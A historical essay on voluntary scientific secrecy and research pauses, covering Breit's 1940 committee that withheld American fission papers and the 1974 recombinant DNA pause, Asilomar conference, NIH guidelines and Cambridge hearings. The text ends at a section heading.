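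Late in May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that should itself split. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He supposed his idea was too speculative to do harm, though he left that for others to judge. He also complained that he couldn't see what principle his colleagues were following, since newspapers had just widely publicised work on separating uranium's isotopes. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that some official effort was under way, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

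This method worked only if Szilard heard about a paper in time. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first and most essential step in the process Turner had predicted. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not realized that their result was relevant to chain reactions. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

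McMillan and Abelson did not know that their result was dangerous, so they were not defying anyone by publishing it. They would have learned of the danger from Turner's paper, but Szilard had just persuaded him to hold it back. Someone who had seen both papers would have spotted the problem, which is a good argument for sending every paper to one committee.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner about secrecy. Unlike Szilard, he had an official position. He was a new member of the National Academy of Sciences and served in a division of its National Research Council, where he proposed that a committee control what American journals published on fission.

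Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart says Breit spoke up around the beginning of June. They may be describing different stages, since the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* puts the proposal in the spring and the formal creation of the committee in June. In a 1975 telephone interview with Weart (*Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled that some of those present were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later told him he had been right.

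The main committee, under the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart, covered every field of possible military interest. Breit took charge of its first subcommittee, on uranium, though he described its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He began writing to journal editors at once, on his own initiative.

An editor who was unsure whether a paper was safe to publish sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other members of the subcommittee, who were Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. They commented on whether the journal should print it, and Breit told the editor the result. The committee let harmless papers through and held back the others, to be shown to a few researchers and published later under their original dates.

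Accounts differ on how much the editors had to send. According to Smyth, they submitted papers when they doubted that publication was wise, but according to the National Academies' history, the journals agreed to submit everything on uranium or other defence research. The difference matters because an editor using his own judgement could have missed the importance of the Berkeley letter, as its authors did.

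Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, and that within a year 237 journals were cooperating with Eisenhart's committee. According to NIST's *World War II Research*, control of the journals became effective only after Hitler invaded Denmark and Norway.

The war made physicists willing to cooperate, and Breit's plan was also much easier to carry out than Szilard's. Szilard had needed scientists in four countries to trust one another, while Breit needed the cooperation of editors in one country and had the backing of its leading scientific body. If the editors agreed, an author who disliked the policy would have trouble finding an American journal to publish in, so the system was less voluntary for authors than for editors.

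The committee also decided informally whom to trust. Breit sent letters to Fermi, Wigner, Urey and others who had no official clearance. He left out Szilard because there was some prejudice against him, so Szilard had no part in running the scheme, though he had worked out most of it. Breit also had great difficulty over the physicist Hans Bethe, whom somebody in a high position considered unreliable. Smyth's description of the procedure includes no way for an author to appeal or for a physicist outside the circle to ask to see a paper.

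### Eighteen papers

Neither Smyth nor Weart says how many papers Breit's committee reviewed. In March 1946, Tate prepared to publish a group of "voluntarily withheld" letters and articles on nuclear physics. His list had 18 items, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), and is the closest thing to a count of the withheld papers. An American Institute of Physics catalogue entry describes correspondence between Breit and Tate about the restrictions, so a fuller count may be possible.

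Eighteen papers is a small number for a field that had produced almost a hundred articles worldwide by October 1939. The list leaves out papers that other journals held back and work that physicists never wrote up. Smyth adds that most American physicists soon went into war work, so the committee received almost no more papers. But the number of papers is a poor measure of what the committee achieved, because two of the 18 reported the discovery of plutonium.

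### From physicists to the state

No law or official order lay behind the procedure, and in that sense Weart is right that physicists alone carried it out, "with no government participation". But Briggs ran a government bureau, and in June 1940 Roosevelt put the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). The uranium committee's members then included Breit, Beams, Briggs, Pegram and Urey, five of the six people on Breit's subcommittee, and Breit often consulted the sixth, Wigner. So almost from the start, the people who decided which papers to hold back were also advising the government on which research to fund.

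Columbia received the NDRC's first uranium contract, for $40,000, a little later, in November 1940. A year after that there were sixteen projects, costing about $300,000 in total. A physicist whose laboratory depended on such a contract had more reason to keep quiet than one who had only received a letter from Breit.

Control of the censorship passed gradually from scientists to the government between 1939 and 1943, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Individuals censored themselves first, then the journals did it for them, then civilian officials took over, and finally the army. Breit's arrangement still nominally existed in June 1945, but physicists ran it independently of the government for a few months at most.

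This secrecy also hurt the American project. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build and sent the Americans a report. According to Wellerstein, the chairman of the American uranium committee did not share it, and a British emissary eventually came to find out what had happened. Smyth notes that a National Academy committee reviewing the same question never received the report either, though he sees some benefit in this because it made the two assessments independent. Officials controlled the information by then, so Breit's system was not to blame for the delay, but the episode shows how restricted circulation can fail when one person does not pass on a document that others need.

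### Releasing the papers

Much of the secrecy became permanent, although Wellerstein said that the people who built these arrangements expected them to be temporary, and even the army's planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. A *Science for the People* review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* says American secrecy grew "one step at a time", beginning with the wish to keep a bomb from the Nazis.

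Szilard had not specified in his 1939 telegram who would decide when the danger was over, and seven years later nobody was quite sure who should decide whether to publish Tate's 18 papers. Tate offered Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, the chance to stop publication. Condon wanted the papers published but worried about "spy scare hysteria" and sent Tate to Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author and that neither the author nor the editor was legally obliged to consult anyone. But he added that publication might break the Espionage Act, and advised Tate to ask the officer in charge of declassification.

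By then Tate thought it was probably too late to stop the shorter letters, and many of the papers appeared in the April 1946 issue. Szilard was meanwhile trying to publish his reactor paper. He had spent years urging authors to judge whether publication was safe for the country, but he now told Tate that an author should not have to make that decision. He ended up checking the paper against the official declassification guide, which was secret.

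The promise of credit was largely kept, at least for the most famous result. The first plutonium letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan, Kennedy and colleagues, 1946), carried a note that the journal had received it on 28 January 1941 and that it had been "voluntarily withheld". Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Less famous authors may have fared worse, since a paper on a minor measurement does little for a career when it is published five years late.

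### Graphite and the German reactor

Weart makes the best-known argument that the censorship mattered. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, gave up on graphite, and relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. If Columbia had published its figure, they might have chosen differently, and the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

The measurements make this look plausible. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and a higher figure means more neutrons are lost. Anderson and Fermi got 3.0 for carbon in April 1940, close to the modern value of about 3.2. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, working in Heidelberg, got 7.5, give or take 1, for pure carbon, and 9.2 for the graphite they had tested. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so even pure carbon was borderline.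 Bothe concluded that carbon "can hardly be considered as a braking substance".

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) returned to the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and reached a different view. They recalculated Bothe's result with modern data and found his experiment fairly sound. He and Fermi had both used an incorrect figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated their absorption values by about a fifth. But most of the excess absorption in Bothe's graphite was real and came from traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Fermi's better number was partly luck, since he had used ordinary commercial graphite and probably underestimated its absorption. When his colleagues repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

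The Germans also discovered the boron themselves. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported it in April 1941, and a German army review of February 1942 mentioned the impurities when it rejected carbon. The reviewers thought making purer carbon was "practically impossible". Siemens, which made the graphite, had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and Germany was desperately short of coke for steel. By the winter of 1941 the army considered uranium research justified only if it would produce something useful in the foreseeable future.

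Park and colleagues point out that the Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. Their supplier insisted, much as Bothe had reasoned, that boron could not be escaping unnoticed from the samples, and Szilard thought heavy water or beryllium might be more promising. The Americans succeeded after they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and got the government to give their orders priority. Germany had no comparable coke to spare and was less willing to pay for the project.

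The story that Bothe's blunder ruined the German reactor comes in good part from Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, who said in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment. Park and colleagues calculate that even one per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption, which is inconsistent with Bothe's data. They credit the historian Mark Walker with showing earlier that Heisenberg's claims should not be taken at face value, though Walker's own account of the German project has its critics.

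These objections are convincing about 1942, when the army made its decision, but less so about 1940 and early 1941. Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 for carbon on theoretical grounds, and Bothe took his own measurement as evidence against the prediction. A published American measurement that agreed with Heisenberg would have been a reason to examine the graphite more closely. Hanle later found a sugar almost free of boron that could have settled the question, but he remarked that the work was probably worth doing only if anyone was still considering carbon. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England, overestimated carbon's absorption much as Bothe did, but they could eventually check their result against Fermi's.

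So secrecy probably did deprive the Germans of a correction they could have used. To change the course of the war, they would also have had to find purer carbon, persuade the army to pay for it, build a working reactor in time, and then extract plutonium and make a bomb. If we generously give each of these four steps an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. These odds are made up, but they show why Weart qualified his claim with "conceivably".

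Historians can check the first part of this story against documents, which record what Bothe measured and what the army's reviewers wrote. They can't check the rest, and one war is too little evidence to establish how often withholding a result prevents a disaster. The war's outcome is also a poor test of whether the physicists chose well, because in the spring of 1940 nobody at Columbia knew that coke shortages would hold the Germans back. Withholding the carbon figure required little sacrifice, since the Americans working on a reactor could still use it, and it was a reasonable precaution against a terrible outcome whether or not it turned out to be necessary.

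### What Flerov noticed

At least one Soviet physicist learned something from the censorship, though Soviet physicists were not its main target. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The bookseller and blogger Ptak says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project.

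Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when most physicists went into war work. Flerov wanted to restart it but could not persuade his colleagues or the government. He then found that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the Americans were hiding a project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one. The New York Review of Books gives this account in its review of a book by the historian David Holloway, but adds that it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

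The censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported that the National Academy and the Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of material. Flerov still had to work out why nuclear physics in particular had disappeared from the journals.

Flerov's conclusion was right, but the missing papers were weaker evidence for it than they seem in hindsight, because nuclear papers would have become scarce even if nobody had been trying to build a bomb. According to TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed*, nearly three in four American physicists were doing military work by 1942, up from one in four a year earlier, and some technical journals had shrunk by half. Many of those physicists were working on weapons and equipment other than the bomb.

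Breit's committee could have made the gap less obvious by encouraging physicists to publish harmless nuclear work, and it did let some papers through. But so few physicists were still doing ordinary research that there was not much harmless work to print. The gap also revealed far less than the missing papers would have. Flerov could guess from it that the Americans took a bomb seriously, but he could not learn the carbon figure or Turner's route to plutonium from the journals. Outsiders in 2026 could similarly try to guess at undisclosed cryptographic findings from official hints.

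## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Breit's committee reviewed papers after physicists had done the experiments, whereas biologists in the 1970s tried to decide beforehand whether to do the work. Paul Berg, the Stanford University biochemist who later led the call for a pause, was one of the first to face that choice.

Berg wanted to use a virus to carry new genes into mammalian cells and see how the genes worked there. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Many people already had antibodies to it, because it had contaminated some early polio vaccine. His group planned to join SV40's DNA to a few bacterial genes. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined the laboratory in 1970, had the idea of also multiplying the hybrid DNA in *E. coli*.

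In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. One of her instructors, the virologist Robert Pollack, worried that *E. coli* carrying a tumour virus might spread from gut to gut and cause cancer. He telephoned Berg, who didn't know him. Pollack remembered the call as unpleasant and Berg thought it outrageous, according to recordings in the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025).

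Berg then asked other people what they thought. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he and about eighty others at a summer school in Sicily that year sat up until midnight drinking beer and discussing the hazards of genetic engineering. He had no hard data showing a danger, but he couldn't convince himself that there was no risk. He also doubted that he had the right to accept that risk on behalf of the people working around him, and by the end of 1971 he had stopped.

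Accounts differ on what exactly he gave up. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg had never planned to put his hybrids into bacteria, while Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes this as the very step he postponed. Both could be right if the step was Mertz's idea. (Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he ran much of the system whose history he wrote.)

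Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* in June 1971. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) explains that the two never sent it because they feared that James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure and their laboratory's director, would take it as criticism and retaliate. Watson was one of the senior scientists who made the public appeal three years later.

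In January 1973 Berg held a first, less famous meeting at Asilomar, on tumour viruses. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case in which a known virus had caused a human cancer. Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling the disease. Watson replied that he couldn't accept those deaths so easily, since the victims might have nothing to do with the research.

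### The Gordon Conference and the Singer-Söll letter

By then, joining DNA had become much easier. Mertz had found that a single enzyme, discovered in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), left sticky ends when it cut DNA, so a laboratory needed only two enzymes instead of six. She recalled that the work went from something probably nobody outside Stanford could do to a possible science project for a bright high school student.

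Boyer worked with Stanley Cohen, who studied antibiotic resistance at Stanford. They used the enzyme to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, reportedly after promising Cohen that he wouldn't. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

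Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs set aside about half an hour on the last morning, when some people had left. Those who remained voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and agreed to publish the letter.

Singer and Söll (1973) told the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that a majority of the conference thought certain hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a study committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary", but they did not ask anyone to stop an experiment. *Science* printed their letter in September, and the Academy asked Berg to take charge of the problem.

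### What Berg's committee asked others to defer

Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. They wanted to hold an international conference the following February, but realised that some of the experiments that worried them would happen before then. Scientists had been writing to ask for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg said later, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, said that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell people not to do these experiments.

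None of the seven was a plasmid expert. When Cohen learned this, he worried that they would restrict his field in particular, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign theirs instead. Boyer and two Stanford scientists also signed, bringing the total to eleven. Cohen signed without enthusiasm, and the letter's unanimity came partly from bargaining.

The committee released the letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974, and *Science* published it on 26 July. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* divides the experiments as follows:

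| Request | Experiments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defer (type 1) | Making new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strain lacks, or that combine resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature | The genes might spread to bacteria that cause disease |
| Defer (type 2) | Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA that copies itself | Bacteria might carry the DNA into people and raise the incidence of cancer or other diseases |
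| Weigh carefully | Joining DNA from animal cells to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria | Many animal cells contain sequences in common with some tumour viruses |

The committee did not ask scientists to stop any other experiments. A biologist who wanted to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, for example, only had to consider the experiment carefully first. Many later descriptions, including the National Library of Medicine's, call the pause a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which makes it sound much broader than it was.

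The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for the conference. Its condition for resuming work, "some resolution of the outstanding questions", was vague, but everyone knew that the conference would take up the matter early in 1975. The pause lasted about seven months, from the letter in July 1974 to Asilomar on 27 February 1975.

### Four days at Asilomar

Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. The NIH paid most of the cost. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the conference ended. David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by reminding the scientists that they had nobody else to turn to if they could not reach a consensus.

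Three working groups prepared advice for the conference. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and the viruses of bacteria, wrote long, cautious recommendations covering many kinds of experiment. Donald Brown's group dealt with DNA from animals and other organisms whose cells have nuclei, and sorted the hazards into three main levels. Aaron Shatkin's group, on animal viruses, had misunderstood the schedule and wrote its draft the night before the conference opened.

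Shatkin's group thought that the existing precautions for moderately dangerous tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. One member, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, disagreed and wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry new DNA into a cell). A day later the whole group signed an amended report that moved towards his position.

Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of Novick's group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Watson called for ending the pause without the restrictions the group wanted. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter.

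Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, which means using bacteria and vectors that cannot survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not completely new, but it gave people who wanted to resume work something to build, and by the next morning one group had designed a safer vector on paper.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers discussed liability. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation to the scientists, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their rules. According to Time, the panel also pointed out that an injured technician might sue the head of the laboratory. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

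According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers had excluded biological warfare from the discussion, one of several limits that critics later attacked.

Berg's organising committee spent the last night writing a statement, and the conference had until noon the next day to accept it. Brenner proposed a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. The rest of the morning went less smoothly, as people tried to change definitions from the floor. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement as a provisional document.

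One observer counted about four hands against, but Fredrickson's sources name five opponents: Watson, Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Two of them had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. Most participants voted yes, but some of that support was weak. Anderson, who remained a fierce critic of the conference, told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had voted yes because he hadn't had time to think the issues through.

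### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the result as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Their main rule was that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Brenner had already recommended graded categories of risk to a British working party, according to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*. The statement has four levels, each of which adds to the precautions of the one before:

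| Level | Expected hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should not be appreciably more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Some probability of an organism able to cause significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside than outside, weakened hosts and vectors |
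| High | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, hosts and vectors that have passed rigorous tests |

Under the conference's recommendations, a biologist who wanted to put random fragments of rat DNA into *E. coli* would need a moderate-risk laboratory, along with bacteria and a vector shown to grow poorly outside it. The conference thought that DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates, such as rats, was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could harm people. The requirements could fall once the biologist had fully characterised a fragment. The same experiment with frog DNA would need only a low-risk laboratory and the safest host and vector available, unless the frog made something dangerous.

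The end of the pause therefore made some experiments harder. In January 1975 a biologist could have put rat DNA into ordinary *E. coli* after careful thought, but in March the same experiment required a better laboratory and weakened bacteria that were still being developed. The conference also kept a few experiments off limits, including work with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

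The day after the conference, the NIH's new advisory committee met and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976 and published them in the *Federal Register* on 7 July. They specified physical and biological containment separately for each type of experiment.

Of the four physical levels, P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, P2 added a few precautions, P3 put the whole laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 required the airlocks and showers used for the most dangerous known microbes. The biological levels were named after *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK1 meant using K-12 itself. EK2 meant using a version altered so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm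 the altered version's safety by feeding it to animals.

A single *E. coli* can become 100 billion in a day under good conditions. If that whole culture escaped, about 1,000 bacteria would survive at the EK2 rate of one in 100 million. This is why the NIH also asked for physical barriers.

### Did everyone comply?

The National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed", and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everyone adhered to it. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, says more cautiously that no violations are known. Violations could have gone undetected, because nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 or required them to report what they were doing.

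There is some positive evidence that scientists observed the pause. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, wrote to the signatories in August 1974 that he would stop type 1 experiments he was already doing, and sent hundreds of copies to other biologists. In France, the government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium that summer through its grant reviews. Objectors mostly complained instead of defying the letter. Anderson wrote to *Nature* that he wished the Americans had been less pompous, partly because a word missing from the journal's printing of the letter made his own long-running research look forbidden.

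The need to publish also helped somewhat to deter violations. A biologist who broke the pause to beat competitors would have had to publish to get credit, and the paper would have described the forbidden experiment. But the pause lasted only seven months, a short time in publishing. Someone could have done the work in December and written it up in the spring, after Asilomar, and the violation might have gone unnoticed.

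An earlier arrangement gives some reason to doubt that all biologists observed the 1974 pause, which didn't require most of them to sign anything. Lewis, the dissenter at Asilomar, worked with unusual hybrid viruses and persuaded the NIH to send such material only to scientists who signed a memorandum about precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of these scientists failed to follow it.

The claim that everyone complied with the pause is weakest for secret military work. The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar, and their spokesman endorsed the consensus. According to a paper from the National Defense University in Washington, the Soviet secret weapons programme nevertheless took up recombinant DNA methods, and its documents from that time remain classified. It is unknown whether the programme did any of the deferred experiments during the seven months of the pause. The evidence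 supports little more than the claim that there was no known violation by the open scientific community.

### The breaches of the NIH guidelines

The best-known breach came two years after the pause had ended. In early 1977 a group at UCSF was racing Harvard and others to clone the rat insulin gene, which meant isolating it and having bacteria copy it. The NIH's advisory committee had just approved a convenient new plasmid, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher, heard about the approval second-hand by telephone, apparently thought it was enough, and started work. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the rat growth hormone gene.

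Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent, but that description fits the start of the episode better than its later stages. According to Cook-Deegan's dates, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid lacked certification. He confirmed on 2 March that he had cloned the gene, and he destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of the laboratory spoke to the NIH. He then cloned the gene again with a plasmid that the NIH certified in April. His superiors announced the success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt.

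*Science* revealed it on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that by October rivals were asking how the group had finished so quickly, since a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments. UCSF and the NIH investigated and took no further action. But in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case relied on facts that those inquiries had missed, and some details were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote.

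The forbidden plasmid was safer than the one that replaced it. Data showing this arrived in May 1977, and the NIH certified the plasmid in July. We can therefore learn something from the episode about whether scientists obeyed the guidelines, but little about how dangerous the research was. The episode also shows why a lack of reported breaches is hard to interpret. Congress was considering bills to regulate the research that spring, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had only just lifted a moratorium on it. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have led to stricter legislation. Scientists who wanted to avoid a law therefore had as much reason to keep quiet about a breach as to obey the guidelines.

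Two other scientists had grants suspended or lost them. Investigators found that Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had openly called the dangers imaginary, had followed the guidelines in his laboratory but lacked the right form on file at the NIH. His grants for recombinant DNA work stopped for five months. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the approval he needed at home. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan counts Cline and the UCSF group as the only known violators.

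### Why biologists could stop

Scientists probably complied mainly because they gave up little by pausing. The pause covered two classes of experiment, a conference would reconsider it within months, and the scientists could publish any work they did afterwards. If all the leading laboratories stopped for seven months, none would fall behind the others. In his 1939 telegram, by contrast, Szilard asked the French to withhold finished results with no end date. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to racing drivers who "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", and doubts that they would accept a permanent limit on their speed.

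The field's small size also helped. About 140 people attended the Gordon Conference and about 150 went to Asilomar, so the signatories knew many of the biologists they were addressing, some of whom relied on them for plasmids. This advantage would not have lasted long, because Mertz's two-enzyme method was simple enough for almost any good laboratory to use.

Most American laboratories in the field also depended on the NIH for money. The NIH had no guidelines to enforce in 1974, but a biologist who embarrassed the field would soon need its reviewers to approve a grant. Industry had little at stake yet, although Stanford later held a lucrative patent on the Cohen-Boyer technique. Privately funded scientists followed the later guidelines voluntarily.

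Many of the biologists were worried. An infection would have reached their own students and technicians first, which made it easier to take a speculative risk seriously.

### What later evidence showed

The feared epidemics never came. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts concluded that recombinant DNA posed no serious risk of turning *E. coli* K-12 into a dangerous gut bacterium. Researchers also found that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the hybrids were less novel than they had seemed. The NIH first substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on research, according to Grace.

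The clean safety record is weak evidence on its own, because for several years biologists did the most worrying experiments under containment or not at all. The discovery of natural gene exchange is better evidence, since it does not depend on how careful anyone was. Together with the studies of K-12, it makes a strong case that the original fears were greatly exaggerated.

But this does not show that the pause was a mistake. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the harmless decades that followed, or by the enormous benefits of the research, because the participants could not have known about either. He is right about the principle. Fire insurance isn't a waste of money just because the house never burns down. In 1974 the possible harm included a contagious cancer, and the pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by seven months.

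*Trust in Science* describes a circular problem that the biologists also faced: they could find out whether the experiments were dangerous only by doing experiments of the same kind. Kourilsky, one of the five who voted no, wrote that benefits and hazards were "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". A permanent ban would have preserved that ignorance. A short pause followed by work in weakened bacteria let biologists learn at less risk, and the better laboratory habits that came with it were useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Grace notes that Berg later counted physical safety precautions among the conference's most important results.

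Some criticism of Asilomar, however, rests on evidence available at the time. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had studied K-12 in the human intestine and presented evidence at the conference that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Novick's report also contained relevant calculations. The participants had too little time to absorb this material, and too few of them knew much about infectious disease. Anderson called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". With more specialists like him, they might have set milder rules for K-12 from the start.

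That objection applies mainly to the guidelines, which slowed far more research than the pause did, and for much longer. The first substantial relaxation of the guidelines came more than a year after the Falmouth meeting, and that delay is harder to defend than the seven-month pause in 1974 and 1975.

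## Whom the biologists answered to

Anderson complained that Asilomar had brought together the wrong experts. Other critics objected to experts settling the matter among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts said the participants had been making public policy and "making it in private".

Janet Mertz, whose planned experiment had set off the controversy, came to a similar view. In a 1977 interview quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she said that society should judge whether a discovery was to its benefit, and that this was "not for us, as scientists, to decide".

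### Who could overrule whom

Formally, the organisers of Asilomar answered to the National Academy of Sciences and had to send it a report. Berg did so on 29 April 1975. Fredrickson recounts that an Academy committee reviewed the report and approved it on 20 May, before *Science* printed it.

But the Academy is a body of scientists, and it had, in Time's words, "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists". Berg chose the committee and decided the final list of participants. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, said the report was written "only to the cognoscenti in the field". The Academy's reviewers could judge whether the science was sound, but they had no more right than Berg to speak for people who lived near a laboratory.

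Biologists with NIH grants answered to the NIH, which was part of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) and so answered indirectly to elected officials. But the NIH was also the main sponsor of the research it regulated. At a public hearing on the proposed guidelines in 1976, Roy Curtiss, who had stopped some of his own experiments two years earlier, warned that people might think the scientists drafting the rules had a stake in them. He suggested consulting people from outside science.

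According to Yi, the historian Susan Wright divides the dissenters at this hearing into people who thought the research was spreading before anyone understood its risks, people who worried about laboratories the NIH did not fund, and people who wanted the public to have more say. The NIH heard them out and issued guidelines much like those its experts had recommended.

At first, companies answered to nobody. Researchers from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended Asilomar, but the guidelines did not bind their employers.

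The rules still affected Genentech indirectly. Boyer co-founded the company in April 1976, and its early insulin work took place in his university laboratory, where the guidelines applied. Cloning the natural human gene would have required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind. Boyer instead hired chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. This was a legitimate way around the rules, and arguably safer, but Genentech did not have to justify it to anyone.

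### The hearings in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard scientists "disagreed violently" about the hazards, according to *One city’s concern*, a newspaper report from the following February. After a local weekly ran an exposé, the city council called a public hearing for 23 June, the same day the NIH released its guidelines.

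Residents crowded into City Hall. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, high school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land", and professors and deans from Harvard and MIT testified. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment.

*Current Opinion* (1976), by the Boston members of Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides. Harvard still did not win the vote. The group also pointed out that less strictly contained experiments continued at Harvard and MIT. It thought these might be just as dangerous, because there were almost no physical barriers between them and the outside world.

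The council extended the moratorium until February 1977, for a total of seven months, about as long as the biologists' own pause. People outside science could now stop an experiment, which they had not been able to do in 1974.

### A board without biologists

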